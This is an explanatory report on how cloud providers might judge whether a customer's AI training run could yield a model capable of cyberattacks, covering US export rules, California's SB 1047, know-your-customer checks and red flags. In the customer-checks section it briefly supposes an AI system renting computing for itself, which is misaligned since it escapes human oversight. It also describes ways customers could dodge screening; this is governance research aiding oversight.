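# How a cloud provider can assess whether a customer's AI training run could produce a model capable of cyberattacks

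## What a cloud provider is asked to judge

Cloud providers rent out computing hardware on which customers run their own software, and some customers use it to train artificial intelligence. In recent years, governments and policy researchers have proposed that providers look at these training jobs and judge whether the resulting model could help someone carry out cyberattacks, that is, break into other people's computers to steal, spy or do damage. This is difficult because the model does not exist yet, and the customer is making it with software that the provider does not normally look at.

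The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) gives the plainest official version of the task. This proposed rule would have required providers to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. A later US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing it receives, not on what a model could do. A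 provider that wants to avoid unknowingly helping to build an attack tool must still assess the model's potential capabilities.

### Provider, customer and reseller

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. Most servers are in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which the US standards institute NIST offers to federal agencies, sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as web-based email, and the provider runs everything beneath it. With platform as a service, the customer brings its own programs and the provider still manages the operating system. With infrastructure as a service, or IaaS, the customer has the most control. It gets processing power, storage and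 network connections and can install any software on them, including the operating system, while the provider keeps control of the physical machines.

Developers who train large models on rented hardware often do so through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider measures each customer's processing, storage and network traffic, usually for billing, so it knows much more about how much a customer uses than about what the customer is using it for.

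An AI accelerator is a specialised chip built to do very many simple calculations at once. Each computer in the data centre, called a node, may hold several accelerators, and a cluster links many nodes to work on one job, or workload. The most advanced models need clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of what providers could do for AI regulation.

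The company that pays the provider is not always the one that trains the model. A reseller holds an account with a provider and passes some or all of the service on to someone else. The provider's customer is then the reseller, and the provider may never have heard of the people doing the training. The Bureau of Industry and Security was particularly worried about foreign resellers, because they might not track who their customers are. Provider and customer can also be the same company, since some AI firms run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would count those firms as providers too, so that they can't avoid a check by calling the work internal.

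### How a model comes to exist

Each model considered here is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Engineers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters. Training adjusts the weights, and a training run is a continuous use of computing power to do this. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

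Training normally happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). This gives it broad knowledge and a general ability to work with language and code. Post-training then shapes particular skills and behaviour. One method is fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

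*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training, the techniques applied after the initial training, though more computing power in pre-training still helps. A customer can therefore take a model that another company has already pre-trained and rent hardware only for post-training. The provider then sees a much smaller job than the one that gave the model most of its general ability.

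During a training run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Checkpoints let them resume after a hardware failure, and let them or someone else test the model before training has finished. Two checkpoints that share a model name can differ a good deal. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports on tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. The institute uses two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out an attack. About a month after the model's launch, a newer checkpoint completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A test result therefore applies to a particular checkpoint and goes out of date if training continues.

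After training, the developer decides who gets the weights. It can keep them on servers it controls and sell access to the model, so it can still watch for misuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and train further, but it then loses those controls over every downloaded copy.

### Why governments turned to the provider

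Rented hardware is an appealing place to apply rules because it is physical. The computing power used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). Training on that scale is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is also much easier to restrict who gets chips than who gets data or algorithms, and the number and speed of chips can be measured. Few companies make the chips or house them in large numbers. Data centres cost so much to build that many developers rent, and those who do must approach a provider before their model exists. Refusing at that point can still prevent a dangerous model from being trained, whereas cutting off one customer's servers does little once a finished model is circulating.

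The same three writers concede that the argument is weaker for small training runs. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the computing used to train GPT-4. A specialised model with a dangerous skill might need similarly little computing, and a rule strict enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models of the same size. This problem grows as better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

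What should the provider actually do? Heim and colleagues give it four roles:

- As a securer, it protects the customer's weights, data and algorithms against theft.
- As a record keeper, it retains high-level information about who used how much computing, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the job matches the customer's description of it.
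- As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off access when a customer breaks the law or the provider's own terms.

Under the proposal, cloud providers would have a role similar to that of banks, which keep records, verify identities and act against illicit payments, and airlines, which check passengers and can deny them boarding. The scheme would apply only to the small number of customers who use computing on the scale of the most advanced models.

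Some of these roles are more practical than others. Providers already keep records and suspend accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible. They think verifying identities and recognising a large pre-training run are likely feasible, but say a provider cannot currently verify the details of a customer's code or data without looking at them directly. Deciding whether a model could help in a cyberattack is the verifier's job, and it may well depend on those details. Under the proposal, a provider could therefore establish how much computing a customer used much more reliably than what the customer made with it.

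### Three questions that are easy to run together

Calling a training run dangerous can mean that the finished model could help in cyberattacks if somebody tried to use it that way, which is a question about potential capability. It can also mean that the customer intends to use the model for attacks, or that other people could come to use it for attacks, whatever the customer intends. A provider that has answered one of these questions may still know very little about the others.

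A developer with no hostile intent can still produce a model capable of cyberattacks, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Yet when the AI Security Institute directed it to attack vulnerable networks and gave it access to them, it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that this kind of skill was a primary reason why Anthropic held back a general release. (An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to break into a system.) Instead, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others to secure critical software. If a provider had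 asked only about the purpose of such a run, it could have received an honest answer about a general-purpose model that is good at programming, and learned almost nothing about the model's capacity for cyberattacks.

Customers who intend harm but are not training a dangerous model are an older and more ordinary problem. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign attackers have rented US servers to steal trade secrets, spy and threaten critical infrastructure, then moved quickly to replacement servers. Such a customer may train nothing, or only a weak model. It may also use existing AI tools, as Bengio and colleagues report that malicious actors and state-associated groups now do. The provider has good reason to close the account, but an estimate of the model's abilities would not have revealed the customer's intent.

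People other than the customer may also use the model for attacks. An honest security firm might train a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks, run it only with their permission, and then publish the weights so that other defenders can benefit. The firm's good intentions no longer matter much at that point, because attackers can download the weights too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that some decisions made during training cannot be revised after an open-weight release, and that versions of the model become difficult to trace once they spread.

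The same people can also get the model through theft. That risk depends partly on the provider's own security, since the weights are on its machines during the run. Heim and colleagues judge that providers' usual protections, together with adequate precautions by the customer, would likely stop opportunistic thieves but not expert attackers with money and patience.

A customer might sell access to the finished model or resell the rented hardware itself. If it resells the hardware, the provider has checked one company while another does the training. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that under the November 2026 rule, suppliers may have to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the information.

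### An example case

In a hypothetical case, a newly founded foreign company asks a US cloud provider for 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, a type of AI accelerator, for 30 days. The company wants to post-train an existing open-weight model rather than pre-train its own. The existing model has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The stated purpose is automated penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses that the owner can then fix.

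## Legal definitions of a model of concern, and what counts as knowing

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have raised two legal questions for the provider in this example: whether the company's penetration-testing model counted as a model of concern, and whether the provider knew enough about it to have to report it to the government. The proposal contains the fullest official answers to both questions so far. It never took effect, and the rule the Bureau issued in November 2026 works quite differently. The 2024 definitions are still worth examining because anyone who tries to write better ones will face the same problems.

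### The definition of January 2024

The rule defined a model of concern by both how it was built and what it could do. The model had to have the "technical conditions" of what the rule called a dual-use foundation model, or some other "technical parameters of concern". It also had to have abilities that somebody could use to "aid or automate" parts of a malicious cyber operation.

The capability test excluded almost nothing. The Bureau listed examples of what a model might aid: finding flaws in software, choosing targets, flooding a service with traffic until it fails, corrupting the data that another AI system learns from, controlling hijacked computers remotely, spreading disinformation, and social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up passwords or access. Any model that can write a polite email posing as someone's bank can help with social engineering. The definition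 gave that equal weight with finding an unknown flaw in a web browser, a much rarer skill. It also set no minimum for how much help a model had to give, and it covered help that an attacker could already get from a search engine.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, made this point in its comments on the rule. It argued that any AI model could help a bad actor with some part of an attack, even if the model only generated phone numbers to dial, so a cautious provider would have to report every foreign customer that used AI. That is a fair reading of the capability test taken alone, which means only the technical test could limit which models the rule covered.

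The rule itself contained part of the technical test. It described a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in many contexts, and performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or could easily be modified to do so. One listed example is a model that enables powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. That is a far higher bar than helping with some part of an attack. But a model of concern had to meet only the "technical conditions" of a dual-use foundation model, and the Bureau did not explain whether these include the dangerous performance or just the breadth and size. If breadth and size are enough, the open-weight model in the example, which has 70 billion parameters, probably passes the technical test before the customer trains it.

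The rule did not define "technical parameters of concern". BSA (2024), a trade association of software companies including Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, called the phrase imprecise and said the Commerce Department had not shown that a parameter count measures risk.

The Commerce Department planned to publish technical conditions later, in separate "interpretive rules", and update them as the technology changed. Any model that met the conditions would count as a model of concern, whatever it could actually do. This provision matters more than the rest of the definition because a provider would never have to apply the capability test to such a model. The Bureau said only that the conditions might include the amount of computing used in pre-training, and it had published none when it asked for comments.

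The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to the procedure as well as the gap. US agencies can issue interpretive rules without first consulting the public. But these rules would have determined which providers had legal obligations, so the coalition argued that the law required public consultation.

There was a stopgap. The White House had written it into section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023, which had also told Commerce to draft the reporting rule. Until Commerce chose its own conditions, a model would count if it met both of these:

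- Training it required more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), on either whole or decimal numbers.
- The machines in the training cluster stood in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at that peak, needs about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

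The stopgap does not address cyberattacks. It would have covered a large enough weather-forecasting model but not a small model specialised for writing exploits. A developer might also have avoided it by splitting one enormous run between two sites. In the example, 1,024 H100s running at full capacity for 30 days cannot come close to 10^26 operations, so the company's model was far outside the category by the order's numbers, though arguably inside it by the rule's wording.

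### When a run became reportable

Section 7.308 of the proposed rule required US providers to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a model of concern. "Training" covered any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, so it included both pre-training and post-training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's infrastructure, and the planned specifications meet the technical conditions. In another, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its computing service, with reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train a model of concern. The investment is reportable even though no training run has started. In a third, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on hardware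 in someone else's building. The US company has to report, and the example puts no such duty on the building's owner.

The Bureau's third example is the most important for a provider. A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, to specifications that fall short of the technical conditions. After training starts, the company adjusts the procedure or learns something new about the model's abilities, which gives it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. The transaction becomes reportable at that point. Reviewing the plan once, before signing, would therefore not be enough.

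But the US company in this example trains the model itself, so it would see the change happen. A provider that only rents out machines might learn of it only from the customer, or not at all. The example is also odd if the technical conditions are amounts of computing, because discovering that a model is unexpectedly good at hacking cannot change whether it meets them. Commerce seems to have expected that some of the conditions would concern capability, though it never specified any.

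A provider had 15 calendar days to report a covered transaction after it occurred or after the provider came to know of it. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to the provider, which then had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The customer did not need permission to begin, so it could start training the day after signing, and a 30-day run like the one in the example could be half over when the report arrived.

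The report had to identify the customer by name, address, ultimate owner, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses from which it used the account. It also had to give the estimated number of operations in the training run, the expected start and end dates, how the customer protected its weights, and any unauthorised access to them in the previous four years. Commerce asked for "information on training practices" too, but the only detail it named was the type of accelerator. It did not specify the training data, the skills the customer was trying to strengthen or any test results, although it could request more information afterwards. The initial report would therefore give an official little basis for judging whether the model could carry out cyberattacks.

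### What counts as knowing

The duty to report applied when a provider had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The Bureau took its definition of knowledge from US export regulations, where the term includes certainty and also awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided finding out.

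Suppose the technical conditions include a computing threshold, and the customer's engineer mentions on a planning call that the company has three more accounts and will run them all as a single job. If the account manager works out that the total very probably crosses the threshold, the provider has knowledge, even though nobody has confirmed the total. If the manager realises what the engineer is about to reveal and asks them to stop, an investigator could infer the same knowledge from the wilful avoidance.

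This standard seems to penalise providers that inspect their customers' jobs. They will find more reportable runs than providers that don't, and each run brings paperwork, a deadline and a possible fine. Counting wilful avoidance as knowledge only partly solves this problem. It covers a manager who suspects something and looks away, but not obviously a provider that has never inspected any customer's jobs because its contracts promise privacy and its business doesn't need the information. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as requiring both a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A provider with no suspicion would not meet that description.

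Other parts of the proposal would have reduced the advantage of not knowing. Every provider would have had to give Commerce a certificate, updated each year, describing the tools it used to detect training runs of this kind, so a provider with no such tools would have had to say so in writing. Commerce could also have assessed providers that it considered risky. In explaining the penalties, the Bureau wrote of what a provider "knows or should know". "Should know" is a stricter standard than wilful avoidance, since a careless provider can fail it. Commerce did not reconcile the two standards or set a minimum for how hard a provider had to look. On balance, the objection still holds in a weaker form, because a provider that looked harder would probably still have owed more reports than a competitor that made less effort to find out.

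The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the run in the example costs about $1.8 million, so the provider could have faced a civil penalty of up to $3.7 million. A wilful violation could also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BSA called criminal penalties disproportionate.

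Regulators can remove the reward for ignorance by treating a failure to answer as knowledge. In 2024 the Bureau asked commenters which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model of concern. The rule of November 2026 goes further for companies that export chips. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau presumes that an exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data centre declines to provide, or cannot provide, enough information to verify compliance. This discourages silence, but the presumption also applies when the data centre has done nothing wrong and has promised its customers confidentiality.

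### What the critics wanted instead

The complaints about wording reflected a disagreement about what the 2024 rule was for. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the proposal's identity checks but thought the Bureau had not made clear what threat the AI provisions addressed. Their criticism was fair, because the Bureau's introduction describes foreign attackers who might train a model to assist their own operations, yet the definition covers any foreign customer with a large enough model, hostile or not. If the danger is hostile customers, Commerce mainly needs to know who they are, and a small model could matter as much as a large one. If the danger is that a powerful model later reaches the wrong people, the customer's nationality is a poor guide, since thieves can steal a US company's model too.

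In a related complaint, BSA asked Commerce to write separate rules for Order 14110 and the older Order 13984, which the proposal had combined. Order 13984 dealt with attackers' abuse of US servers.

The critics were closer to agreement on the threshold. BSA suggested 10^26 operations, and Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted a compute threshold that Commerce would adjust over time. BSA acknowledged that a threshold would catch harmless jobs, because providers cannot tell what a customer is using so much computing for, and that it would miss small but powerful models. A number would have fixed the vagueness that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained of, but it would have measured operations instead of cyber capability. Feldgoise and Dohmen proposed the threshold as the definition of "large" and would have had Commerce determine "potential capabilities" separately.

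Both trade bodies also argued that providers lack the information to judge a customer's model, and that the customer should be responsible for it. The coalition asked for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a provider that relied on its customer's statement about whether the model met the conditions. BSA proposed that the customer report directly to the government and that the provider only check that the customer had done so.

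A customer could lie on either form. The coalition's own comments cite a US broadcasting precedent that offers a partial remedy. Video distributors can rely on programmers' certificates unless they knew, or should have known, that a certificate was false. If the same exception applied to cloud providers, they would have to compare a customer's statement with what they can observe themselves, such as the size of the order.

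BSA also raised a legal obstacle, the Stored Communications Act. This US privacy law generally bars providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the kind of record. A report under section 7.308 would have consisted largely of such records. The Act allows some disclosures with the customer's consent, so a provider might have been able to write consent into its contracts, but BSA did not think any of the Act's exceptions covered these reports.

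The proposal had no good way to stop customers from switching to providers it didn't cover. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that a duty on US providers alone could push both honest and dishonest developers towards foreign providers, and they advised waiting until allied governments had complementary rules. The Bureau also proposed that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider would not count as a US provider, so the company in the example could perhaps have avoided a report by signing with its existing supplier's foreign subsidiary.

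### What came after the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended both the interim threshold of 10^26 operations and the instruction to make providers report foreign training runs. Commerce had not finalized its proposed rule by then, and it appears not to have done so since.

The 2025 revocation did not affect Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. That order provides for identity checks on foreign customers and lets Commerce restrict foreign persons or countries linked to abuse of US servers, but it creates no duty to report AI training. An executive order therefore still supports the part of the 2024 proposal about identifying customers, but not the part about their models.

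Since then, US policy on foreign AI training has relied on export controls. On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance about training models for companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. The bureau warned that exporters may need a licence if they know that a cloud provider will use advanced chips to train a model for such a company, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered US persons who support the training. Because this test depends on the model's end use, it could cover a weak model for a military intelligence service but not a much stronger one for an ordinary business.

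Sending certain advanced chips to a company requires a licence if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That requirement dates from November 2023, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, and applies even if the company receives the chips elsewhere. It was less clear whether these companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

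The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) came closer to regulating models directly by putting an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework's new requirements, and it rescinded the framework with the November 2026 rule.

That rule regulates renting by counting hardware. According to WilmerHale, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The 1,024 H100s in the example total about 16 million, so that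 order exceeds the limit even though it falls far short of 10^26 operations.

The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it covers data centres outside the United States, whoever runs them, including US companies. An operator is responsible for the chips in its possession even if it had no part in importing them. Separate sites count together if they share workloads as a unified whole, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work across them. A data centre that acquired its chips for permitted customers also needs authorisation before it switches them to a prohibited use. If the provider in the example keeps its chips in the United States, the requirement does not appear to apply to the order, wherever the customer has its headquarters.

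The rule requires data centres that already supply "significant" computing to the restricted companies to obtain a licence within 90 days if they wish to continue, but WilmerHale points out that it neither defines "significant" for this purpose nor identifies the prohibition on which the requirement is based. It is also unclear whether Commerce has the authority to impose all of the rule. The Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but the bill has not become law.

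For a provider worried about cyberattacks, the larger limitation is that training a model to write children's stories requires the same licence as training one to write exploits, if the same company rents the same chips. A company headquartered outside the restricted group of countries could train the exploit-writing model for itself without triggering the threshold. The rule considers a model's function only in its exemption for data centres that supply computing solely for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. Commerce was therefore able to write a test of function into a licensing rule, but this test separates ranking from generating and doesn't distinguish harmless language models from dangerous ones.

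### California's computing-cluster clause

California's legislature had tried another approach in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. The bill was mostly about developers, but one clause dealt with companies that operate computing clusters. That clause used the same figures as Order 14110 (networking above 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second) but dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre.

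When a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", the operator had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose, assess whether it intended to train such a model, keep records, and be able to shut down the customer's training promptly. At first, a covered model would have been one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, with a lower threshold for fine-tuning an existing covered model.

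This duty was more workable than the one in section 7.308. It depended on how much computing the customer used, which a provider already measures, and it applied to domestic and foreign customers alike. Providers also had less to gain from ignorance, because an operator that failed to ask would have broken the law whatever it knew. The operator also had to be able to stop a run, whereas the federal proposal mainly required a report.

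But the operator had to assess whether the customer would train a large model, which is easier than assessing whether the model would be dangerous. The bill defined the dangers, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, but left the developer to assess them. Newsom objected to the focus on size, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The company in the example wants a specialised model, but its 1,024 chips are at most a few per cent of the cluster the bill described, so the clause would not have required the provider to ask it anything.

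## Checking the customer and the stated purpose

A provider can question a customer even if no law requires it, and the best time is before the customer gets access to any chips. Most of the proposed questions come from banking. From the answers, a provider can learn a good deal about who a customer is, less about what it intends, and very little about what its model will be able to do.

### Where the idea came from

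Banks check their customers to make money laundering and terrorist financing harder, a practice known as "know your customer" (KYC). In May 2023, Microsoft proposed something similar for AI data centres in *Governing AI*. Governments would license both the developers of highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Developers would have to "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centres, and for sensitive uses the data centre's operator would have to know who was using the model. Microsoft also suggested that operators report computing use that looked like a large training run, and leave it to a regulator to investigate.

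Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it runs data centres of this kind. The technology newsletter Interconnected supported customer checks for cloud providers but warned that they would strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) describes in detail how providers could check their customers. The checks would begin at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million, so they would affect only a handful of customers. The provider would verify the company and its owners, ask what the computing was for, keep records, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. It would not need to see the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim thought the scheme was practical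 because chips are scarce and anyone who wants thousands of them usually has to negotiate with a sales team.

Their scheme would rely on other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known attackers, to deal with smaller models that could help with cyberattacks. The run in the example costs about $1.8 million, far below their threshold. A provider can still ask their questions about an order of that size, but it will have to ask many more customers than they had in mind.

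### What each question can establish

Egan and Heim would have the provider start by collecting the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, senior managers and tax number, and checking them against government registries. An honest company has these ready because its bank has already asked for them. Egan and Heim also want the provider to confirm that the customer is a legal entity, in case an AI system ever tries to rent computing for itself. Registry records can show that a company exists and who is formally in charge, but not whether it does any business or whether the person on the sales call works there.

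A US fraud case shows how much computing someone can obtain with a few company names. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, Charles O. Parks III defrauded two well-known cloud providers of more than $3.5 million in computing, which he used to mine cryptocurrency. That is nearly twice the price of the run in the example. Parks opened numerous accounts under various names, with email addresses from companies he ran himself, the department said. He persuaded the providers to raise his computing limits and let him pay later. When they asked about odd usage and unpaid bills, he deflected their questions, and they accepted his answers for too long.

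The provider would also check who owns the company. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company, directly or indirectly, or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would collect each owner's name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. This can connect an unknown company to a known person. But five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the 25 per cent threshold, so they would count as beneficial owners only under the vaguer test of control. An owner can also hide behind a chain of shell companies, which do no real business, or pay someone else to hold the shares.

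Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make this harder, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. For a foreign customer, the provider depends mostly on whatever registry the customer's home country keeps.

Payment from a bank account in the company's own name is mildly reassuring because the bank has made its own checks, although these are meant to detect dirty money rather than dangerous models. Egan and Heim would treat an unclear source of capital as a sign of high risk, and might cut off a customer who could not explain it. It is useful to ask a new company with a large order where its money came from, since someone must have provided it, but the investor may itself be a front. Payment in advance shows only that the customer can pay, though it would have limited the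 losses in the Parks case.

Sanctions lists are the clearest check. The US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals names people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business, and the Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. If the customer or an owner is on either list, the provider has a firm reason to stop. A clean result means much less, because a company founded last month is unlikely to be listed yet. Interconnected noted in 2023 that listed organisations were already using subsidiaries and shell companies to get cloud computing.

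Egan and Heim therefore add weaker signs of a link to a country of concern, such as a manager who currently works at one of its research institutions or large data transfers to or from the country. Many honest scientists and companies would show these signs, and none of the signs relates to what a model can do.

Egan and Heim ask only for a "high-level overview" of the customer's purpose, and they concede that a provider will find it hard to verify. Some providers sell confidential computing, which prevents them from seeing the customer's data. A provider can still compare the stated purpose with the order, because training a model and running a finished one differ in the number of chips, the hours and the way the chips are connected. The provider should ask for an explanation if a customer claims to run a chatbot but orders a cluster suited to training. This comparison can expose a clumsy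 lie about the kind of job, but not one about what the customer will do with the model.

The remaining questions are how the customer will protect the model's weights and whether anyone has stolen from it before. The provider can check some of this itself, such as whether the customer's staff need a second proof of identity to log in. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected that providers would have to rely on customers to report past breaches and how they test their models for safety. A customer has a reason to leave out an embarrassing breach, and may not know about a recent one. The provider also can't see what happens to the weights after they leave its machines. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

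Finally, the provider can ask whether the customer will keep the model to itself, sell access to it or publish the weights. A written answer gives the provider grounds to act if the customer breaks its word during the contract. But nobody can verify in advance that the customer will follow its plan. For example, the company may run out of money next year and sell the weights.

### Why intention is hard to infer

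OpenAI has faced the same problem with users of its models. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to fix the flaws or exploit them, and the request reads the same either way.

A firm that tests its clients' defences needs a model that can find weaknesses and show that they are real, and so does a criminal hacker. Both would train the model on past security flaws and have it practise on deliberately vulnerable systems, and both would want the same chips for about the same time. The difference is that the firm has permission from the owners of the systems it goes on to attack. Data about the computing job doesn't show whether a customer has that permission, so a provider has to look for evidence of it in contracts, client references and the professional history of the people involved.

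These documents show how the company has behaved so far, but its purposes can change. A testing firm may lose its clients and start working for a government that wants to spy on journalists, or it may change owners. Even if the firm stays honest, someone may steal or buy the model's weights. A 30-day rental can produce a model that people use for years, so the risk lasts much longer than the period covered by the provider's question about intention.

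### When the customer is not the user

Even a careful provider may check the wrong party if its customer is a reseller. Egan and Heim recommend that the provider look into such arrangements "where relevant", but a reseller has a commercial reason to keep quiet about them, because its clients could buy directly from the provider instead. The provider can use the contract to forbid the customer from passing on access to the hardware, or to require it to name the end user and let the provider check them, though a dishonest reseller could still give a false name.

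Better document checks at intake don't prevent the misuse of stolen accounts, because the customer's documents are genuine. An attacker who logs in with an employee's password benefits from the company's good record. It would be hard to order a thousand accelerators this way without a salesperson calling the real customer. It is easier to take over a cluster that the company has already rented, or to use its account for smaller jobs. Strong login protection helps prevent this, as does calling a known contact before any large change to an order.

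A customer refused by one provider can also go to another, or split the work among several. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates customer checks as technically straightforward for a single provider and says the hard part is coordination between providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, though US competition law limits what competitors may tell each other. Egan and Heim cite an official statement that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats would be unlikely to break that law. Providers could also use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. This method works only if the customer gives both companies matching details, which someone with two shell companies would avoid doing.

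### Sorting the red flags

A red flag is a fact that calls for further inquiry but proves nothing by itself. The fullest official list of red flags relevant to AI chips is in guidance that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 13 May 2025. The guidance concerns companies that try to evade export controls (Arnold & Porter, *Rescind and Replace*, 2025), not companies that train attack models. The recommended checks include a customer's incorporation date, ownership structure and data-centre capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*.

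The security consultancy Coalfire gives two of the flags: a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and a sudden increase in what a customer asks for. US controls on these chips began that month, so a buyer that first appeared afterwards might be a front for one that the controls cut off. The first flag makes sense for export controls, but it is too broad for a provider worried about cyberattacks because it covers every start-up founded since then.

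The table below lists flags from the guidance, flags from Egan and Heim, and some that follow from the problems above. A provider should keep the three groups separate because they call for different inquiries.

| Bears on | Red flag | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company is new or has never bought advanced chips | It is a start-up |
| Identity | Its registry entry, website and staff details do not match | It has recently merged or changed its name |
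| Concealment | It will not name its owners or the end user | It has promised a client or investor confidentiality |
| Concealment | Several accounts share payment details or staff | Departments of one company buy separately |
| Concealment | Nobody can explain where its capital came from | An investor wants privacy |
| Purpose | The order is much larger than the stated project needs | Failed runs and experiments can take up most of the computing |
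| Purpose | It switches from running a model to training one | The project has changed |
| Purpose | It plans penetration testing but cannot name a qualified tester | It is still hiring |

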